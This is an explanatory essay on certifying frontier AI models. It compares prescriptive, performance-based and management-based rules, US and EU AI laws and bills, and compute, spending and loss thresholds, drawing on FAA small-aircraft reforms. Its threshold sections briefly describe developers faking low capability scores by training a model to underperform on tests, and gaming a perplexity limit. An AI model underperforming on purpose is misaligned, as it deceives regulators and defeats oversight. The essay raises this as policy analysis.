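# Prescriptive versus performance-based certification for frontier AI systems

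## Certification and the ways to write a requirement

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or a body it recognises, that a product or developer meets stated requirements. Aviation has the best-known version. When a company designs a new light aircraft for the American market, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks the design against its airworthiness rules and, if the design meets them, issues a type certificate approving it. Legislators in the United States and Europe are now deciding how much of this approach to apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available.

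Certification requirements can be prescriptive or performance-based. A prescriptive requirement specifies the design, material, method or test an applicant must use. A performance-based requirement specifies the result and leaves the method to the applicant. Both approaches have been used for small aircraft, where the FAA kept largely prescriptive rules for decades and then moved to mostly performance-based ones in 2017. Choosing between them is harder for AI, because a developer can change how it builds and tests its models several times in the years it takes to pass a rule.

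### What a certificate adds

Three other legal tools closely resemble certification: a duty to disclose, an audit of a firm's own promises, and liability after harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most capable AI models, is a useful example because it touches on all three.

Under the bill's disclosure duty, a developer would have to publish a report with each new frontier model, giving its intended use, the restrictions on it and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Nobody has to judge those results acceptable, so a developer that honestly published alarming results would have met the duty in full. The bill also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model without a current statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contact details, and is filed with a fee. The provision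 does not let officials refuse it on the ground that the model is dangerous, so it does not work as a safety licence.

An audit goes further because an outsider looks inside the firm. Each large developer would write a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and would hire an auditor every year to report whether it had "substantially complied" with that framework. A developer could therefore pass by faithfully following a weak framework. To address this, the bill directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the audit's value would depend heavily on how demanding those requirements are.

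Under liability, a court asks, after someone has suffered harm, whether the defendant behaved with proper care. Its advantage over every other tool here is that nobody needs to foresee the harm and write a rule against it. It is weakest for the harms the bill addresses, those with dozens of casualties or over a billion dollars in damage, because the finding comes too late for the victims and the damages may exceed what the defendant can pay. Certification can also remove liability. The bill would shield the private bodies it licenses to assess developers from nearly all lawsuits, leaving only claims for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

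A certificate differs from all of these because an assessor other than the maker, acting with public authority, checks the product or the firm against a requirement the firm did not write, and can find that it falls short. The scheme's designers decide separately whether the product must wait for that finding, as aircraft do, or can stay on sale during the assessment, subject to correction or suspension if it falls short.

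### Three ways to write the same rule

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. Prescriptive rules intervene when the firm acts, by dictating the technology. Performance-based rules intervene at the output, by setting a result. What they called management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage, by requiring a firm to plan for and manage its own risks without fixing either the design or a measured result.

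Suppose a city wants tenants to survive a fire at night. It could write any of these rules for landlords:

| Kind of requirement | The rule | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Fit a mains-powered ionisation smoke alarm to the ceiling of every bedroom and hallway. | Whether the alarms are there |
| Performance-based | Ensure that a fire in any room wakes every sleeping occupant within two minutes. | Whether people would in fact wake in time |
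| Management-based | Assess how fire could spread in the building, write a plan for warning occupants, hold drills and revise the plan every year. | Whether the plan exists and the landlord follows it |

An inspector with a ladder can check the prescriptive rule in a few minutes, and any two inspectors will agree. The landlord knows what will satisfy them before spending anything. But photoelectric alarms respond faster than ionisation alarms to smouldering fires, and a landlord who fits them breaks the rule even where the tenants are safer. A landlord can also satisfy the rule with an alarm that a deaf tenant cannot hear.

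The performance-based rule allows the photoelectric alarm, and a vibrating pad under the deaf tenant's pillow, without amendment. But the city can't set fire to occupied flats to check that tenants wake up, so it needs a substitute test, perhaps a laboratory smoke test plus a minimum sound level at the pillow. Once the city accepts that substitute, it becomes a means of compliance, which is a particular design, analysis or test procedure that an authority accepts as showing that a requirement is met. This brings back some prescription, in the means of compliance rather than in the rule itself. The landlord can still propose a different test, which is the purpose of the arrangement, but if the accepted test is poor, landlords will install alarms that pass it and fail to wake some tenants in a fire.

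Prescriptive rules give certainty and are easy to check, but they go out of date quickly. Outcome rules allow new designs, but they are only as good as the measurements used to check compliance. The difference is one of degree. For example, requiring an alarm to reach 85 decibels at the pillow is less prescriptive than requiring a specific alarm, but more prescriptive than requiring that the alarm wake every occupant.

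Coglianese and Lazer argued for management-based requirements where prescriptive and performance-based ones both work poorly, because firms differ too much for one design to suit them all and government can't readily measure the results. AI fits that description well, and *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), by Coglianese and Colton Crum, makes the case for management-based AI rules. The obvious worry is that an inspector who reads a company's safety plan learns little about whether it would prevent harm.

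The usual argument for regulating AI lightly is that it changes quickly. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against prescriptive rules, but it doesn't by itself favour transparency over performance-based rules, which are meant to remain applicable when methods change. The case for transparency over performance-based rules also depends on the premise that nobody can yet measure the outcome well enough to hold a developer to it, and much of the disagreement about certifying AI is about that premise.

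### Where lock-in enters

Lock-in is the persistence of an early design, measure or method because rules, equipment and habits have been built around it. Everyone who buys the equipment, learns the test or collects data in the old format adds to the cost of switching, so an alternative eventually has to be good enough to justify retraining everyone and replacing their equipment. Often the people who would pay for the change are not the ones who would benefit. Some lock-in is useful, since a stable test lets people compare results across years. It becomes harmful when the established design, measure or method no longer reflects how safe a system is.

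In a certification scheme it can enter at five places.

A coverage threshold is the level of a measurable quantity, such as weight, training computation or revenue, that determines which rules apply. The quantity is a proxy for danger, and it can become less accurate over time. If developers learn to get the same capability from less computation, a computation threshold starts to miss models it should cover. The U.S. House bill would let officials raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so correcting this problem would take another act of Congress.

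The familiar way for a requirement to keep a technique in use is to name it, but softer wording can have a similar effect. The bill calls for developers to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" practices into their frameworks, and even a good new safety method is not widely accepted in its first year.

An authority may state a requirement as an open outcome but recognise only one test as the accepted method of showing that it has been met. Applicants will mostly use that test, because persuading officials to accept another takes time and may fail. Relying on one test is riskier for AI models than for smoke alarms, because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on whatever the test measures.

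Assessors who have spent ten years reading one kind of evidence trust it, and they have little to gain personally from approving something unfamiliar. To counter this, the bill would require a body applying for a licence to assess developers to explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology. It would also require officials to revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete.

The last place is the equipment in use. Piston-engine aircraft in the United States still mostly burn 100LL, a leaded gasoline, and rewriting the fuel rule would not change the engines already flying or the tanks at the airports. Software is easier to replace than an engine, but businesses build their own systems around a particular model, and once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for download, nobody can recall the copies.

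Turning a prescriptive requirement into an outcome loosens the requirement. It does nothing directly about the other four.

### The AI rules in force and proposed

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These are mainly management-based requirements, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way of meeting them. No authority certifies the models, but the Act uses something close to certification for "high-risk" applications such as certain medical devices. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before sale, and in some cases an independent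 body carries it out and issues a certificate.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law is a management-based requirement with disclosure duties, and no outsider makes a finding about the model or the firm.

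Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments agreed with the legislature brought it close to the California law, with similar requirements for frameworks and incident reports. The act takes effect in January 2027 and does not create certification either.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and by October the American Enterprise Institute counted it among three enacted state laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It differs in requiring developers to undergo independent third-party audits, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column on Washington policy. An audit report goes beyond disclosure, but it doesn't give the state the power to grant or withhold approval. The state laws cap total liability at between $1 million and $3 million, according to the same column, which is a small sum for the companies concerned.

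The federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 after circulating a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a single national standard whose duties increase with the developer's size. All developers would make disclosures, and large ones would also keep safety frameworks and hire auditors. The largest would also retain an independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. This last duty is performance-based at its core, because the verifier judges the measures against a stated level of risk mitigation instead of the developer's own promises.

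This nearly amounts to certification as defined above. A recognised body would give a signed opinion on whether a developer's measures, or its planned corrections, meet a public requirement. But the developer could release a model before receiving the opinion, and an unfavourable opinion would not take the model off the market. Only the Secretary of Commerce could do that, by emergency order, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Zweifel-Keegan observed that the June draft involved no pre-market review or licensing of models, and the same is true of the July text. The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. It does not define "new", so it is unclear how much of the three state laws would survive.

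The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In August, Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. He also wanted to add language on containment after an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the mandatory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Two days later, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

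The White House has taken a separate route with an executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a government review before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Developers who take part give the government access up to 30 days before wider release, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) explains. Participation is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. The tests therefore do not lead to certification. In early August an official confirmed that the administration had finalised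 the detailed framework, but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in autumn 2025, comes closer to the aviation model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes how the bill would require developers above a computation threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme for testing before release. Certification requires not only compulsory testing but also a standard, set in advance, that a model can fail.

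## Deciding which aircraft and which models are covered

Before an authority can hold a product to a standard, it has to decide which products the standard covers. Ideally it would cover only the dangerous ones, but nobody knows how dangerous a design is until someone has examined it, and a coverage threshold is meant to decide which designs to examine. Lawmakers therefore use a proxy that is easy to measure instead.

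This proxy can cover harmless products, whose makers then pay for scrutiny that protects nobody, or miss dangerous ones. Even a well-chosen threshold gradually becomes too broad or too narrow as technology changes. Makers also respond to the threshold, since a design just under it is cheaper to bring to market than one just over.

### Weight, seats and stall speed

Until 2017 the FAA sorted small airplanes largely by weight and engine type. Airplanes in the normal, utility and acrobatic categories could weigh up to 12,500 pounds and carry up to nine passengers, while multi-engine "commuter" airplanes could weigh up to 19,000 pounds and carry up to 19. Within those categories, some requirements changed at 6,000 pounds or depended on whether the engine was a piston or a turbine. Light airplanes were usually simple, and in the final rule that replaced this system, the FAA (2016) explained that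 the divisions had once made sense because weight and propulsion were clearly related to performance and complexity.

Then manufacturers began building light airplanes that were fast and complicated. Cirrus's Vision Jet, which the FAA certified in 2016, has a maximum takeoff weight of 6,000 pounds, about 500 more than the Beechcraft Baron, a piston twin designed in the 1960s. The FAA kept such airplanes safe by adding tougher requirements, often taken from the rules for airliners. Some of those requirements also applied to simple, slow airplanes because they were in the same weight class. Reducing one error had made the other worse, and the FAA concluded that certifying a new small airplane took too much time and too many resources.

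The new rule took effect on 30 August 2017. It kept the outer limits of 19 passengers and 19,000 pounds but dropped the old divisions within them. Level 1 airplanes carry at most one passenger, level 2 two to six, level 3 seven to nine and level 4 ten to 19. Each level also has a low-speed and a high-speed class, divided at 250 knots or Mach 0.6. Seat count is a more durable proxy than weight because it reflects how many people a crash would endanger, regardless of advances in engineering. Neither seats nor speed depends on the engine, so an electric airplane fits into the scheme without a new category.

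Light-sport aircraft, a class of simple aircraft whose makers declare compliance themselves, had a stricter weight limit. Under the definition the FAA adopted in 2004, a light-sport airplane could weigh no more than 1,320 pounds at takeoff, or 1,430 if it operated from water. It could have at most two seats, one piston engine and a top speed of 120 knots in level flight. Its stall speed, the slowest speed at which the wing can hold the airplane up, could be no more than 45 knots with the flaps retracted.

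Cessna's two-seat Skycatcher shows how little room the weight limit left for safety features. The airplane weighed about 830 pounds empty, and full tanks added 144 pounds of fuel. That left roughly 345 pounds for two people and their bags, and two 170-pound adults would use nearly all of it. Adding a whole-aircraft parachute, at around 30 pounds, would have meant carrying five gallons less fuel. Stronger landing gear, which matters in a training airplane because students often land hard, would also have reduced the weight available for people, bags and fuel. When the FAA proposed a change in 2023, it argued that removing the weight limit would allow sturdier structures and more safety equipment.

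The resulting rule, Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC), appeared in the Federal Register on 24 July 2025. Since 22 October 2025, a sport pilot has been able to fly an airplane with up to four seats, but with only one passenger, if it stalls at no more than 59 knots with the flaps retracted. Since 24 July 2026, manufacturers have been able to certify new light-sport airplanes with four seats, a top speed of 250 knots and a stall speed of up to 61 knots with the flaps extended. Neither set of limits includes a maximum weight, but the stall-speed limits still restrict weight indirectly. Stall speed rises with the square root of the weight carried by each square foot of wing, so a heavier airplane needs a bigger wing or better flaps.

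MOSAIC also loosened the limit while changing what it measured. An airplane at 59 knots has about 72% more kinetic energy per pound than one at 45, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. When accident rates before and after the rule are compared, it will be hard to separate the effect of the better proxy from that of the looser limit.

Still, stall speed is a better proxy than weight, partly because designers stay under a stall speed limit by enlarging the wing or the flaps, which makes the airplane land more slowly. To stay under the weight limit, they left out structure, fuel and equipment. Training computation is a poor proxy in this respect, because a developer can stay under a computation threshold by training more efficiently and end up with a model that is just as capable.

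### The computation thresholds and who can change them

Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform while training a model. A common estimate for the main stage of training is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. The developer knows the number of parameters and tokens before training starts.

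The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission and may try to show that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

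The usual American threshold, 10^26 operations, is ten times higher. It comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same figure. According to the National Law Review, the law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

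An earlier version of the California bill let the state's attorney general adjust who was covered. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators removed this power and instead asked the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, with more every year, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the statute's criteria for a good definition: developers should be able to tell before training whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

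The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, also starts at 10^26 operations. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Above that line the U.S. House of Representatives text sorts developers into tiers by money:

| Tier | Revenue over the previous 36 months | AI development spending over the same period | Main duties added at this tier |
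|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Reports on models and incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework and annual audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by an independent verification organization |

A developer must meet both money tests to enter a tier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a research-stage company could spend well over $10 billion before it earns anything. Such a company would fall outside the middle tier too, so it would not even have to write a safety framework. This is plausible, since Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 with no product on sale. King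 would apply the duties to any developer that meets either test.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be able to raise these thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether "an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. Yet the same clause also requires each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which may call for a decrease. If better algorithms made a model trained with 3 x 10^25 operations dangerous, the Under Secretary would be required to cover it but could not lower the threshold to do so.

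There are reasons to let officials raise thresholds but not lower them. Inflation and growing budgets push more companies over a fixed dollar threshold every year, and cheaper chips push more over a fixed computation threshold. Letting an official lower a threshold would also let them regulate companies that Congress never meant to cover. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, for setting the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 operations. He wrote in a post that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

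Sacks is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computation gets cheaper. Whether that is a mistake depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover the best few models of the day, the threshold should rise with them, but if it is meant to cover any model that could help kill dozens of people, the threshold should follow the computation needed to build one, which is falling. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, not by how a model ranks against its rivals, so the clause that allows the threshold only to be raised fits poorly with the bill's purpose.

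### How fast a computation threshold ages

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the computation. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 x 10^25 after one year and 2.8 x 10^24 after two. It would fall below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months.

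The rate is uncertain and may differ between skills. If the requirement fell threefold a year, which is close to some earlier estimates for language models, it would still drop to about 1.1 x 10^25 after two years, roughly a ninth of the American threshold. A slower rate would delay the problem by a year or so.

Evidence from a leading developer suggests that the problem already exists. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that many used "considerably less" and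 notes a later clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning. The low figures therefore do not result from leaving out the later stages of training, which the FRONTIER Act would count.

Anthropic would probably remain covered as a company, because a developer qualifies once it has trained a single model above the 10^26 threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models, having exceeded it. But several of the bill's duties apply to individual models. A developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, and its safety framework must cover each of its frontier models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall outside both requirements, however capable they were. A rival that never crossed 10^26 would have no duties under the bill, regardless of its revenue and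 spending, because the two upper tiers include only companies that count as frontier developers.

### Measuring money, capability or loss instead

Developers can forecast spending, as they can computation, and accountants already know how to check it. The weakness of a spending threshold is that budgets change even faster than algorithms. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that money pays for serving customers, which the FRONTIER Act does not list as development spending. Even so, a threshold of $10 billion over three years would have looked enormous in 2023, and one company spent nearly that much in a single quarter of 2026.

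A developer could also lower its recorded spending by having a partner buy the chips or run the training. The bill partly addresses this by counting affiliates' spending and by treating a cost the same whether a company books it as an expense or an investment. Computing power supplied by an investor that doesn't control the developer would be harder to count. Efficiency gains also weaken a spending threshold, as they do a computation threshold, because a capability that needs fewer operations costs less.

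Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about. King suggests that a model should also qualify as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any of several benchmarks, which the Commerce Department would choose and update. Any single benchmark becomes outdated as models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. A model can't legitimately score much above 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A legal threshold of 95% set in 2020 would therefore never have covered any model.

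An index that combines many benchmarks stays useful longer, because its maintainers can add harder tests as models approach the maximum score on old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, as a reference page titled *Epoch AI* explains. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It can place two models on the same scale even if they were given different tests, provided enough other models were given both. Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. A legal threshold would need a single index controlled by a public body.

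Coverage tests also reverse the usual incentive to cheat, because a company trying to stay below a threshold wants a low score instead of a high one it can advertise. A low score is easier to fake, since the developer can withhold useful tools during the test or train the model to do badly on the relevant questions. A capability score is also unavailable until the model has been built, and it is useful only if the tests measure the dangerous abilities, which is hard to do.

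In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text they have not seen, a measure that falls between computation and capability (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Researchers call the average prediction error on such text the loss. Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity. A perplexity of two means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Pachocki wanted developers to agree not to go below certain levels until they could understand and monitor their models better. He proposed a voluntary limit, but a legislature could use the same measure to decide which models to cover.

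Loss has an advantage over computation because it registers improvements in pretraining (the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text) that use no extra operations. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity in OpenAI's data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A regulator tracking only the number of operations could have missed some or all of that change.

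It misses reinforcement learning, however, and Kaplan made this one of his three objections to using loss as a limit. Anthropic's comparison of OpenAI models, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports it, makes the point clearly:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
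| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A law that covered every model with a loss below 0.89 would include GPT-4.5 but miss o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that developers could shift the figure by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. They would also have a reason to seek more of their gains from reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous route. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes a related worry that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

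Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how a perplexity limit could be gamed. A model that never used the letter Z could surely still be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its measured loss would understate its abilities. An inspector would probably notice a missing letter, but subtler versions would be harder to spot. Larsen et al. still thought perplexity limits would do some good as one measure among several.

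A loss threshold would also become outdated. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He found that at a fixed perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. He was unsure whether this carries over to the leading closed models. If it does, models that stay just outside a fixed loss threshold would become more capable every year, through advances outside pretraining that loss does not measure. The threshold would also be hard to apply across companies because each measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the values.

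### Computation as a first filter

Training compute does better on California's criteria than on accuracy. A developer can estimate it before training, the calculation is simple, and outsiders can check the result against data centre records. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argued on similar grounds that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, but should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. Spending is about as easy to forecast but is less informative about any particular model. Developers can measure loss and capability only once they have a model to test.

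Developers can also game rules based on computation. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains abilities that would have taken far more computation to learn from scratch. The AI Act's recitals count the computation used to generate such training data. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention that computation, so a developer could argue that only the small model's own training counts.

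The more serious objection is that the filter may soon let dangerous models through. backslashN read Kaplan's figures as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train such models. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that a model at the level of Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations to train with the newest methods. Even if he is right, the margin is thin and would disappear within months on the sixfold estimate.

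A crude initial filter is acceptable if it errs towards covering too many models and a closer examination follows. That argues for a threshold below 10^26 operations, with light duties for developers just above it and heavy duties only for those whose models prove capable. The financial tests in the FRONTIER Act already spare small companies the expensive duties, which answers much of Sacks's complaint. But the bill has no way to cover a capable model that used little computation. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models, and King's benchmark trigger would be another way to cover them.

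How often thresholds are reviewed matters, as well as whether they are raised or lowered. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold that was right when reviewed will be six times too high after a year and 36 times too high after two. The Under Secretary would have to review the federal thresholds only every two years, and no change would take effect for at least another 180 days.

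## Rewriting a design rule as an outcome

Part 23 of the American aviation regulations sets safety requirements for small airplanes. It took effect in 1965 and drew heavily on a code from the 1940s, when a small airplane usually had one or two piston engines and controls worked by cables. The FAA amended it more than 60 times over the next half-century. In December 2016 the agency replaced most of the text with required outcomes, and it published its reasons for each change and the objections it had received. That record shows what a regulator gains and loses by rewriting a design rule as an outcome.

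### How the old code handled new designs

Some of the old requirements looked general but assumed a particular kind of airplane. Section 23.45 required manufacturers to measure performance from standard temperature up to 30°C above it, because heat reduces a gasoline engine's power. Batteries can perform worse in the cold, so an electric airplane could have complied without being tested in its worst conditions. The FAA repeated the assumption in its draft of the new rule and corrected it only after European regulators and trade associations pointed out the problem. The final rule covers temperatures both above and below standard that could reduce performance.

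Under the old code, the FAA had two main ways to approve a design that didn't fit. If an airplane had a novel feature that the code didn't cover, the agency could write special conditions, which are extra requirements for that design alone. If an airplane didn't meet a rule as written but made up for it in some other way, the agency could find that it had an equivalent level of safety. To make such a finding, officials had to work out the rule's purpose, so they were already reasoning about outcomes case by case.

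These case-by-case decisions were slow and hard to predict. A committee that advised the FAA on the reform reported a prevailing view among manufacturers that the only way to reduce the business risk of certification was to avoid novel designs and test methods.

The best-known case involves spins. An airplane stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. If one wing stalls more deeply than the other, the airplane can spin, rotating as it falls. Section 23.221 required a normal-category single-engine airplane to recover from a short spin within one more turn, or to pass tests showing that it resisted spinning.

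Cirrus did neither for its SR20, which the FAA certified in 1998. The outer part of each wing has a drooped leading edge that keeps producing lift after the inner part has stalled, so the pilot can still control roll. The airplane also carries a rocket-fired parachute that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground. The FAA wrote special conditions for the parachute and accepted the overall design as equivalent to the usual demonstration of spin recovery. In the handbook for the larger SR22, Cirrus lists the parachute as the only approved way to recover from a spin.

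It is hard to say whether the two are equivalent. A parachute can save a pilot who has forgotten how to recover from a spin, and it also helps after a mid-air collision. But the pilot has to pull the handle in time, and Cirrus measured a height loss of 920 feet between the start of a one-turn spin and stable descent under the parachute. Competent regulators asked for different evidence about the same airplane. European authorities also wanted some spin tests, so Cirrus flew more than 60 spins and recovered from all of them.

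### The reform, from 2008 to 2016

The FAA and industry began a study of the certification process in 2008. Their 2009 report recommended putting general requirements in the law and leaving the details to standards written by industry committees. In August 2011 the agency set up a rulemaking committee of manufacturers, trade associations and foreign authorities, which delivered its recommendations in 2013. The committee called prescriptive requirements a major barrier to building safer new airplanes and to adding safety equipment to old ones. Its members knew the problem firsthand, but many also stood to save money from looser rules.

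In November 2013, Congress passed the Small Airplane Revitalization Act, which required the FAA to replace prescriptive rules with performance-based ones by December 2015. The FAA missed the deadline. It published a proposal in March 2016 and received 692 comments, most of them supportive, then announced the final rule, amendment 23-64, on 16 December 2016. The change had taken eight years, although nearly everyone involved supported it. Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Overhauls General Aviation Airworthiness Standards* (2016) quotes the transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, as saying it would cut costs and encourage innovation "without sacrificing safety".

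### What happened to the spin rule

The new section 23.2150(b) is one sentence: single-engine airplanes not certified for aerobatics "must not have a tendency to inadvertently ...". The table shows what happened to the main parts of the old section.

| Old section 23.221 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Recovery from a "one-turn spin or a three-second spin" | No longer required, except that aerobatic airplanes must still recover from spins of up to six turns |
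| Recovery within "one additional turn" | Also dropped, though aerobatic airplanes still have a limit of one and a half turns |
| Optional tests of spin resistance, such as holding full rudder with the stick fully back | Removed from the law but still accepted as a means of compliance |
| No unrecoverable spin from "any use" of the flight or engine controls | Kept for aerobatic airplanes only, and narrowed to "any typical use" |

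The new sentence changes not only the level of detail but also the goal, from mainly recovering from a spin to preventing one. The FAA explained that it had tested airplanes for spin recovery for decades, yet the same airplanes still went out of control too close to the ground for even experienced pilots to recover.

Because the rule includes the word "inadvertently," an airplane that a determined pilot could force into a spin can still comply if it is very difficult to spin by accident. Manufacturers can therefore get credit for better stall warnings or a flight computer that resists dangerous commands, as well as for the shape of the wing. The FAA also accepts a stick pusher, which pushes the nose down before the wing stalls.

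The word "tendency" caused more trouble. Air Tractor, which makes crop-spraying airplanes, said it would be difficult to prove that an airplane met the requirement. American Champion, another manufacturer, noticed that the FAA had described the standard in three ways, including "substantial departure resistance". The FAA replied that "must not have a tendency" was the standard. It left the question of how much resistance is enough to the means of compliance, which an industry committee was still drafting.

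A commenter called Optimal also objected on safety grounds, warning that airplanes that are reluctant to spin tend to be reluctant to recover. It wanted to keep the recovery test until the new designs had built up a record. The FAA agreed that this had been true historically but dropped the test anyway. The choice is reasonable if most fatal spins start too low for recovery, but a pilot who spins one of these airplanes at a safe height may be worse off than before.

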